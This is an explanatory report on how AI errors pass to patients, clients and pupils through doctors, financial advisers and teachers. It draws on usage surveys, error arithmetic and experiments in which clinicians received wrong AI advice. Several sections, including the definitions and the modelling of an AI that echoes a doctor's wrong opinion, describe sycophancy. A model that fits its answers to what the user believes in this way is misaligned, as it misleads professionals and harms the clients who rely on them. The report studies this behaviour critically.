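# How AI errors reach the public through doctors, financial advisers and teachers

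## How AI output reaches clients through a professional

Many people receive the output of artificial intelligence (AI) second-hand. A doctor, financial adviser or teacher gives an AI system a question or task, and the result reaches the patient, client or pupil as the professional's own advice, letter or decision. For example, a patient writes through her clinic's online portal to ask whether she can take ibuprofen with her new blood-pressure tablets. A language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) drafts a reply. The doctor reads the draft, perhaps changes a sentence, and sends it, and the patient receives it as a message from her doctor.

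If an AI-drafted reply about a tablet overlooks the patient's kidney disease, the doctor's reading of the draft is the last check before she takes it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of US doctors reported using AI to draft replies to patients' portal messages, up from 9% in 2024.

A *professional intermediary*, such as a doctor, is a person with recognised expertise who uses AI output to serve a client to whom they owe duties. Such a person may stop the AI's errors or pass them on. They may also make the errors more believable, since a patient who would hesitate over a chatbot's answer will probably hesitate less when the same words come from her doctor.

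### Three forms of passing on

The amount of AI output that clients see varies considerably, as does the professional's ability to deal with mistakes in it.

Clients sometimes never see the AI output that a professional relies on. A doctor, for example, may look up a treatment on an AI tool and then write a prescription. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research on 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians submitted 270 million queries in that period. Of these queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly on treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. If the AI makes an error that the doctor misses, the patient sees only the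 prescription and cannot tell that software had a part in it unless the doctor mentions it.

In other cases, such as a portal reply or an adviser's follow-up email, the client receives the AI's own words under the professional's name. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* gives figures from the British survey service Teacher Tapp in which teachers used AI for letters to parents (41%) and for school reports (39%). AI lesson plans reach pupils indirectly, when a teacher presents the model's selection of facts and activities. Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, asked ten history teachers how they would request a lesson plan from a chatbot, and most wrote a broad prompt with little more than a topic and a grade level. When the output is text, the professional can at least correct any word of it, and the client can keep it and show it to someone else.

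A score or a flag gives the professional much less to work with, because it has no sentences to correct. Software marks a shadow on a scan as suspicious, rates an investor's tolerance for risk at seven out of ten, or labels part of an essay as probably copied. The professional acts on the result or disregards it, often without seeing how the software produced it. The client sees only the consequence, such as a biopsy or an accusation of cheating.

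Some tools fit more than one of these forms. A client may never read an AI tool's notes from a meeting with an adviser, yet the adviser may base next year's recommendation on them. If the notes omit the client's remark that she will need her money in two years, then by the time the omission leads to a bad recommendation, nobody is likely to go back and check them.

### Why a professional might catch an error, or spread it

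Professionals are most likely to catch AI errors in their own field. A cardiologist, for example, should notice a wrong dose of a heart drug. But the OpenEvidence researchers found that clinicians often asked about matters outside their specialty, which Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, named as one of its two main lessons. People understandably consult a tool about what they know least, but they are also least able to spot wrong answers there. The study covered who asks and what they ask, and did not measure patient outcomes.

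The professional also has information about the client that the AI lacks. A doctor may remember that a patient stopped taking her last prescription after a week, and a teacher knows which pupils cannot yet read the worksheet. This lets the professional catch advice that is sound in general but wrong for a particular person. It is less useful for catching plain factual errors. Trust and colleagues cite an earlier study of ready-made teaching materials, in which teachers tended to adapt the materials to their pupils' needs, engagement and abilities but seldom improved the content itself. If teachers treat AI-written materials the same way, they could edit them carefully and still leave in a false date.

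Professionals also act out of duty and fear of sanction, since they answer to licensing bodies, employers and courts. The CFP Board, which certifies financial planners in the United States, has issued an ethics guide on generative AI. According to PLANADVISER's *AI: From 'in the Loop' to in Control*, the guide says planners must check AI output for accuracy, completeness, omissions, conflicts of interest and bias.

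Workplace rules on AI are patchier. In a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers in February and March 2026, only 18% had any formal guidance on AI from their school administrators, and 34% had no guidance of any kind (Malek Ash and Senseman, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*). Among registered investment advisers, a class of US adviser that often works in one-person practices, 78% said their firm had no written policy on AI (Hess, *AI Adoption Set to Rise Amongst Advisors*). Teachers and advisers without guidance can still face a complaint or a lawsuit, but nobody tells them how much checking is enough.

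In Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. This saving is a large part of AI's appeal, but it also discourages careful checking, because reading a draft closely enough to find a subtle mistake uses up some of the time saved.

Clients who trust a professional are less likely to check the advice themselves. If the patient had asked a chatbot her ibuprofen question herself, she might have called a pharmacist to confirm the answer. She has no such reason to doubt her doctor, and she may not know that AI was involved. In one survey that PLANADVISER cites, 79% of financial advisers would not raise the subject with clients.

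Because each professional has many clients, an AI error that would mislead one person using a chatbot directly can reach many people. A teacher who copies a wrong answer into a worksheet gives it to thirty pupils, and perhaps to next year's class as well. An adviser who picks up a mistaken rule about pension withdrawals may repeat it to every client near retirement. Equally, a teacher who spots the error protects all thirty pupils.

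### Terms for good and bad reliance

*Over-reliance* means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting AI advice that is right. The same professional can do both. Suppose software reads 100 scans and gets 90 of them right. A doctor who accepts every reading passes on ten errors. A doctor who overrides twenty readings without knowing which are wrong will, on average, reject eighteen correct readings and catch two wrong ones. How often professionals overrule a system is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of how well they check it.

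*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. It leads to over-reliance, but even a careful reader can rely too much on AI output when an error is hard to see. Some professionals worry about the bias in themselves and their colleagues. One independent adviser quoted in PLANADVISER's *RIAs Lead Financial Advisers in AI Tool Use* warned that AI "could create complacency".

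*Sycophancy* is a fault in the model, a tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants, whether or not that is correct. If a doctor types "this looks like migraine to me, do you agree?", the model may agree only because of how the question was phrased. The doctor may then mistake the reply for an independent second opinion.

*Clinical decision support* is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient, such as by giving a likely diagnosis, a warning or a treatment. People in the industry often use the phrase more loosely. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) uses it to include searches of the medical literature. The article covers a November 2026 survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily.

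### How many professionals use AI

For doctors, the American Medical Association's survey is the most useful because the association published its question and its list of uses. Between 15 January and 2 February 2026 it surveyed 1,692 US doctors, of whom 1,342 answered this question: "Which, if any, of these AI use cases do you currently incorporate into your ..." From a list of 17 uses, 72% picked at least one, 19% picked none, and 9% were unsure what their practice offered. The association's headline figure is 81% because it adds the unsure doctors to the users, so 72% is the better measure of use. The association labels the 81% "awareness or use" in its report, but presents it in its press release as the share of doctors who use AI.

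The 72% includes both doctors whose only AI tool writes up visit notes and doctors who ask AI for help with a diagnosis. The growth since 2024 is also a little uncertain. That year, 48% picked at least one use, but the list then had 15 entries, and the association warns against strict comparison.

The evidence on financial advisers is weaker. ISS Market Intelligence, a research firm, surveyed 466 US advisers in June 2025 and found 48% using AI tools. Hess's public summary for the firm describes advisers "incorporating AI into their general workflows" but does not give the survey question. PLANADVISER reports that 58% of the advisers who used AI summarised information with it and 55% generated written content. It gives a figure of 19% for investment recommendations or building portfolios. If that is also a share of AI users, only about 9% of all the advisers surveyed used AI for either purpose.

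More recent figures are higher, partly because the surveys count AI use differently. T3 / Inside Information's *Live from T3* (2026) summarises a yearly survey of advisers' software with 2,906 responses. It found that 52% used at least one search or generative AI tool, up from 41% in 2025. The survey counted notetakers separately, and about 43% used one, so an adviser whose only AI tool was a notetaker would not be included in the 52%. InspereX, a company that distributes bonds and other investments, surveyed 783 advisers between 27 March and 7 April 2026 and found that 70% used at least one AI tool of any kind. Of those users, 73% reported gains in client communication and follow-up. All of these surveys come from businesses that serve advisers. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that between half and 70% of advisers use AI.

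Of the three professions, teachers have the best-measured AI use. Gallup surveyed 2,232 US public school teachers from a nationally representative panel between 18 March and 11 April 2025. It asked whether they had used "any AI tools, like chatbots, adaptive learning systems, or other interactive AI platforms" for their work or teaching during that school year. Sixty percent said they had, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, though a single use was enough to count. Thirty-two percent used AI tools weekly.

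The share has barely moved since. Ipsos (2026) asked teachers whether they had used AI "to help with any of your work or tasks as a teacher", without specifying a period, and 62% said yes. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) gives Gallup's newest figure, 59%. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports EdWeek Research Center findings that use held steady over the past year. Little of this use happens in front of a class. In the Ipsos poll, 74% of teachers did not use AI during lessons on any day of the school week.

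The task figures from the American Medical Association, ISS Market Intelligence and Gallup run the same way in all three professions:

| Profession | Background work | Text or materials for clients | Judgement about a client's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (share of all who answered) | Research summaries, 39% | Replies to patients, 19% | Help with diagnosis, 17% |
| Advisers (share of AI users) | Summarising information, 58% | Written content, 55% | Recommendations and portfolios, 19% |
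| Teachers (share using AI for the task at least monthly) | Preparing to teach, 37% | Worksheets, 33% | Grading, 16% |

The figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the rows have different bases. In each row, judgement about the individual client comes last.

That ordering may not hold for long. Fidelity Adviser Solutions (2026) found that 40% of British advisers worked at firms "using or implementing" AI for suitability assessment and reporting, up from 11% a year earlier. This is the step at which an adviser establishes that a product fits the client's circumstances. "Implementing" includes firms that have not started using the AI yet, so actual use is presumably lower, but the rise is steep, and a mistake in this task can put a client's savings in an unsuitable product. The corresponding task in American schools is grading, where Malek Ash and Senseman report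 that 58% of teachers have had no guidance on how to use AI.

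## What theory predicts about a human check on AI advice

A professional who checks AI advice removes some errors but adds others when he rejects good advice and makes a mistake of his own. A short formula shows how these effects combine and when a professional with an AI does better than either would alone.

### The errors that reach the client

Suppose an AI reads scans and a doctor sees each reading before he decides. Four numbers describe the pair:

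- e is the AI's error rate.
- a_w is the chance that the doctor accepts wrong advice.
- a_r is the chance that he accepts right advice.
- h is his error rate when he decides for himself.

A patient gets a wrong answer if the doctor accepts a wrong reading, or if he rejects a reading (wrong or right) and then errs himself. The share of patients who get a wrong answer is therefore:

e·a_w + e·(1 − a_w)·h + (1 − e)·(1 − a_r)·h

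In a hypothetical example, an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a doctor working alone is wrong in 20%. The doctor accepts 60% of the AI's wrong advice and 80% of its right advice.

| How the error arises | Calculation | Errors per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts wrong advice | 0.10 × 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Doctor rejects wrong advice, then errs | 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Doctor rejects right advice, then errs | 0.90 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 3.6 |
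| Total | | 10.4 |

The doctor alone would make 20 errors, and the AI alone would make 10. The AI's help nearly halves the doctor's errors, but patients would do very slightly better if he passed on every AI reading unchecked.

Over-reliance accounts for 6 of the 10.4 errors, but those six would have reached patients without the doctor too. The pair makes more errors than the AI alone because, when the doctor rejects advice, he corrects 3.2 of the AI's errors (0.10 × 0.4 × 0.8) but introduces 3.6 of his own.

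The acceptance rates in this example are close to those measured in an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). On questions where the AI had low confidence, participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

### When the pair beats both

To beat the AI, the doctor must fix more errors than he introduces. Rearranging the formula gives the condition:

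(1 − a_w) / (1 − a_r) > [(1 − e) / e] × [h / (1 − h)]

The left side is how many times likelier he is to reject wrong advice than right advice. In the example it is 2, but it has to exceed 2.25. A small improvement would be enough, such as accepting less than 55% of the wrong advice, accepting more than about 82% of the right advice, or lowering his own error rate to just below 18%. If he accepts right and wrong advice equally often, the pair's error rate is a weighted average of his and the AI's, so it can never be lower than both.

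Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version for yes-or-no decisions. If the human never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the pair does better than either alone under two conditions. The AI must be wrong in most of the cases where the human overrules it, and the human must have been wrong in most of the cases where he switches to the AI's answer. In seven sets of clinical data they examined, the pair did better than either alone in only three. In one of the other four, 12 radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI. When they overruled the AI, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. With the AI they were right 77% of the time, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time.

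In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The formula also gives a simpler reason, which is that a more accurate AI leaves the doctor fewer errors to fix and more good advice to wrongly reject. If the AI's error rate falls to 2%, the doctor has to be more than 12 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice for his check to reduce errors. If he rejected each at the same rate as before, he and the AI together would make 5.3 errors per 100 patients, compared with two for the AI alone.

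Better explanations of AI advice can lead people to accept more of the wrong advice as well as more of the correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of cases. With a bare recommendation, participants accepted 67.8% of its correct advice and 56.2% of its wrong advice. With a fuller breakdown and explanations, they accepted 77.4% and 64.6%. They were no better at telling which advice was wrong, and responded appropriately more often overall only because they accepted more advice and most of it was right.

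### What the formula assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that h is the same in easy and hard cases. A doctor would probably also miss a faint fracture that the software misses.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. For cases where one person and the AI disagreed, they looked at the decision of a second person who had not seen the AI's answer. This second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong, which is when a check matters most.

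If the doctor in the example still has an average error rate of 20%, but a rate of 50% in the cases that the AI gets wrong, the pair's errors rise from 10.4 to 11 per 100. The true effect may be larger, since a doctor who finds a case hard may also rely on the AI more. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites evidence that workers rely more on AI in harder tasks, even where the AI is less accurate.

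The formula also treats all errors as equal. A doctor who misses misspelt names but catches every dangerous dose is useful even if his total number of errors is no lower than the AI's. The formula also assumes that a doctor who rejects the advice then decides as if he had never seen it, which is hard to do with a finished draft on the screen.

It also matters when the human sees the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI relied on it too little. They mostly kept their own answer, and switched only 34% of the time when the AI was right. The researchers therefore propose that the human and the AI judge each case separately, with a second human to settle disagreements. With the error rates in the example, and if all errors were independent, this would reduce the total to 7.2 errors per 100 patients, fewer than the doctor or the AI would make alone. It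 would require a second doctor for 26 of every 100 patients. The method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten real datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It suits a diagnosis better than a letter to a patient, where there is no single answer to compare.

### When the AI agrees too readily

Sycophancy also weakens the check, because a sycophantic AI repeats the doctor's own errors to him as advice. Suppose again that he is wrong in 20% of cases, and that an AI whose errors are independent of his is wrong in 10%. Both are wrong in 2% of cases (0.20 × 0.10), so the AI contradicts at least 90% of his errors.

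Now suppose the doctor, who is wrong in 20% of cases, includes his opinion in the question. When that opinion is wrong, the AI adopts it half the time. In the other half, the AI answers independently and still errs a tenth of the time. Both are then wrong in 0.20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 11% of cases. The figure of one half is illustrative; the actual rate depends on the model and on how the doctor words the question. A test in which nobody gives the AI an opinion would still show an error rate of 10%.

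The AI's agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. On a yes-or-no question, when an independent AI agrees with a doctor, the doctor is right 97% of the time. If the AI echoes half of his opinions, right or wrong, that drops to 87%, and a doctor who does not allow for this will be too confident. The echoing AI will contradict only nine of his errors per 100 patients, compared with 18 for an independent AI.

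Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user. In their model, a user tells a chatbot their hypothesis, and it replies with examples chosen to fit. The user treats these examples as new evidence about the world and updates their beliefs accordingly. The average belief across many users stays the same, but each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis they started with.

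An experiment tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all the numbers were even. Of those who worked with an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that obeyed it. Solving a puzzle is very different from making a diagnosis, but the mechanism requires only a user who mistakes a chatbot's repetition of their own view for evidence.

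Something similar happens without sycophancy when the doctor and the AI rely on the same facts. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a physician who does not realise that the AI's recommendation already includes a test result he has considered. If he starts at even odds and the test justifies 80% confidence in a disease, counting it twice takes him to 94%. In their model, this double-counting can make advice from a weak AI worse than no advice. Where the overlap is large enough, a physician with AI advice is never the best choice, however good the AI becomes.

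### Errors that many professionals share

The arithmetic so far covers one doctor, but thousands may use the same model. Suppose 1,000 doctors, each with one patient, put the same question to an AI that gets 10% of such questions wrong. If each doctor uses a different AI with independent errors, about 100 receive a wrong answer, and the number rarely falls outside 80 to 120. If they all use one model that always answers the question the same way, there is a 90% chance that none receives a wrong answer and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 100 either way, but if the shared model is wrong and the doctors accept 60% of wrong advice, 600 patients receive the same error at once.

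Computer scientists call reliance on a single algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a crop that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even without such a widespread failure. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each does better by adopting a more accurate shared ranking, yet both may end up with worse hires than if each had relied on its own judgement. This result depends on competition, because the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, when a fresh assessment might have found someone better. Patients do not compete for a correct diagnosis, so the theorem does not carry over to medicine, although the risk of many simultaneous failures does.

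Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have overstated the dangers of relying on a single algorithm. Critics usually complain that a shared hiring algorithm will shut some people out of every job, but Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without work whichever algorithms firms use. That argument applies poorly to medicine, because the number of patients who can be diagnosed correctly isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single algorithm forgoes the "wisdom of crowds", the gain in accuracy from combining varied judgements. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when it comes from one algorithm. Medical errors should be easier to fix for the same reason, since a developer could correct each one once for every doctor.

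The loss of variety matters most to a patient who wants a second opinion. With the numbers in the first example, two doctors who use independent AIs would both be wrong about her in 1.1% of cases. If they use the same model, the figure is 4.8%, even if they never speak to each other.

Using a model from a different company helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of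 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Why checking weakens as errors become rare

The formula treats the doctor's acceptance rates as fixed, but they probably depend on how good the AI is. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described over-reliance on automation as "misuse", and listed workload and the automation's reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that *automation complacency*, a failure to monitor a system closely enough, arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A doctor who answers messages between appointments has such competing tasks.

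Part of the explanation is the effort that checking takes. Suppose a doctor needs a minute to check a draft and catches half of the errors. If 10% of drafts contain an error, he finds one every 20 minutes. If 1% do, he finds one every 200 minutes. In a formal model by Huang and colleagues, the benefit of checking shrinks in proportion to the AI's error rate. The workers in the model have no bias and weigh effort against results. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) adds that a rational person may accept AI advice even when he would have been more accurate himself, if the gain is not worth the effort.

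A better AI can lead to worse decisions. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a person can make an effort to be certain of the right answer. Suppose the effort offsets a tenth of the value of a right answer. If the AI has a 12% chance of error, he checks and is always right. If a better AI has an 8% chance of error, he doesn't check and is wrong 8% of the time. Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 recruiters, who assessed job applicants with AIs of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, and spent less time on each application.

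How much clients are harmed when a professional stops checking AI advice depends on how useful the checking was. If the doctor in the first example stopped, his errors would fall from 10.4 to 10 per 100. But a good checker, who accepts only 30% of wrong advice and 90% of right advice, makes 6.2 errors per 100, and that would rise to 10 if he stopped. His employer may lose too. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a worker who stops putting in effort at a level of AI quality where the firm would still want it.

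Even a professional who means to check every draft may miss errors, because people are bad at noticing rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and the effect has proved hard to reduce.

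In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls and sometimes asked what they had been thinking about. In most of their analyses, wandering attention explained most of the tendency to miss rare targets. Finding a T is simpler than finding a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph, so the exact figures should not carry over to AI drafts, but the attention of people checking those drafts may well wander too.

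### Why clients cannot tell whether anyone checked

In many trades, customers notice careless work and go elsewhere. They cannot easily do so with what economists call *credence goods*, goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cough gets better, as she would have done anyway. An investor whose fund falls in value does not know whether the advice was bad or unlucky.

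Markets for expert services work poorly, according to *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), because experts regularly use their greater knowledge to defraud or overcharge clients, so some clients stay away. An adviser can neglect to check AI output without being dishonest. One who spends ten minutes on each AI-written recommendation and one who skims it can charge the same fee, and their clients probably won't see the difference. If few errors come to light, neither adviser learns much about his own mistakes, and the careful one gains little from the extra work unless the threat of a lawsuit gives him a reason to do it.

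*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* suggests that generative AI could change this relationship, since it gives almost anyone access to expert knowledge. A patient can now check her doctor's advice with a chatbot. But if the doctor used the same model, or one that makes similar errors, the chatbot may repeat the mistake.

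## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong AI advice

Researchers can't easily measure how often doctors in a clinic accept wrong AI advice, because nobody there knows at the time which advice is wrong. They therefore mostly use *vignette studies*, experiments in which professionals work on written cases instead of real clients. The researchers know the right answer to each case, so they can put an error into the AI's advice and see who notices it.

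### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. They published the trial in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive recommendations without errors and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

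Three reviewers who did not know which advice each doctor had received then scored the doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with the faulty advice scored 73.3% on average, and those with the error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with the faulty advice and 90.5% with the error-free advice.

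The average probably understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because both groups had sound advice on the other three cases. If the whole difference arose in the three cases with errors, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

But the comparison group had error-free AI advice, and no group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether wrong advice leaves doctors worse off than no advice. Good advice presumably raised some scores, so the 14-point gap includes that benefit as well as the harm from bad advice. If doctors without AI would have scored 73%, the planted errors did no net harm, and the gap came entirely from the help that good advice gave. If they would have scored 85%, the errors account for all of it.

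### Wrong advice compared with no advice

A larger experiment did include that comparison. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The usual causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient may have several at once. Each clinician worked through three written cases without AI, then six more with an AI that scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100.

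On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians who saw its prediction chose the right treatment 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working alone. They more often gave unnecessary treatment (55% of the time when the patient did not have the condition, up from 40%) and failed to give treatment the patient needed (41%, up from 31%).

The size of the harm is less certain. Everyone did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or boredom may explain part of the fall. A second group saw an AI that withheld its wrong predictions. Their accuracy on those conditions was 55%, also below 62%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

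Jabbour and colleagues also chose their cases so that half of the AI-assisted ones had at least one prediction for the AI to get wrong or withhold. Where errors are less common, the same AI can do harm in some cases but still help on balance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians who work in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The AI made its errors itself; the researchers did not plant them. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

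Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions (35%) in which they were right at first and the AI was wrong. This is a high rate, because a doctor who already has the right answer is in the best position to catch an error. Even so, physicians fixed almost five errors for each one they introduced. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the question twice. The physicians with AI did no better than the AI would have done alone.

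### Whether it matters that the advice comes from AI

In a reply to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from any source has a similar effect on doctors. If they are right, the trial shows something about how doctors handle advice in general but little about AI. Qazi and colleagues had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so their data cannot show whether the argument is correct.

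In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

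Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy in both groups of physicians, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were no better at resisting it. Doctors who express scepticism about AI in surveys may therefore still follow its wrong advice.

This supports the reply, with some reservations. Among the internal and emergency physicians, the effect of the label was close to significance (p = 0.08), so the experiment does not rule out a modest difference. More importantly, Gaube and colleagues held everything constant except the label, and in practice AI advice differs from a colleague's in other ways. They point out that doctors usually ask a colleague only after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can present its conclusion at the start and prompt the doctor to look for evidence that fits.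 The order may matter less than expected, since a 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

The bigger difference is scale, since thousands of doctors may get the same wrong advice from one model. Even if doctors are no more likely to accept wrong advice from AI than from one another, they may end up accepting far more of it from AI.

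### Drafted replies to patients

Sending a drafted reply to a patient requires less of a doctor than making a diagnosis, because the text is already complete and he doesn't have to commit to an answer of his own. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts. Twenty primary care physicians from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 simulated patient messages. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, and four of these drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

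Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. About 67% of the faulty drafts went out with the error still in them, including the 35% to 45% that went out unedited. Roughly a quarter must therefore have gone out with the error after the physician had changed something else, so an edited draft is weak evidence that somebody checked the facts in it.

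Ninety percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% called them safe to use. It is unclear how much the drafts contributed to the errors, because nobody in the experiment wrote replies from scratch. A busy physician might have left out the same warning without AI. That explanation is more plausible for omissions than for false statements, which a physician would have had to invent.

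In *The effect of using a large language model*, an earlier study from the Mass General Brigham hospital group, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 invented messages from people with cancer. Six radiation oncologists assessed the drafts and judged that there was a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the dangerous drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was. These ratings apply to the drafts before any doctor had corrected them, so they are not the rate of harm to patients, although people sometimes read them that way.

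The oncologists' edits are more relevant to whether a human check works. The oncologists had first answered the messages without AI, in 34 words on average. GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words, and the edited versions 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. The drafts gave more education and self-care advice than the doctors had, but told patients to come in less often. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting GPT-4's assessment of the case, not just its phrasing.

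The oncologists also agreed with one another more when they used the drafts. Their agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This may be an improvement, but doctors who start from the same draft will also agree when the draft is wrong.

Drafts have improved since then. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written each reply. Drafts from Epic, a maker of medical records software, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from a hospital's own systems averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the clinicians expected to spend less effort editing them. Better drafts presumably contain fewer errors, but the study did not establish that they were safe.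 Clinicians may also check a draft less carefully if it seems to need little editing.

### When patients' results contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn to distrust a faulty AI once they see how their patients fare. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician had to treat 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both halves. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

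In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered if they received the drug and 20% if they did not, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both types of patient, but the physicians' ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" type and 51 for the other.

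The physicians' own treatment choices helped to hide the AI's mistake. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, simply because more of them got the drug. To see that the label was wrong, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each type. But a physician who followed the AI closely would have left few "highly sensitive" patients untreated, on average about three out of 30.

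The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, although the correct rating was zero.

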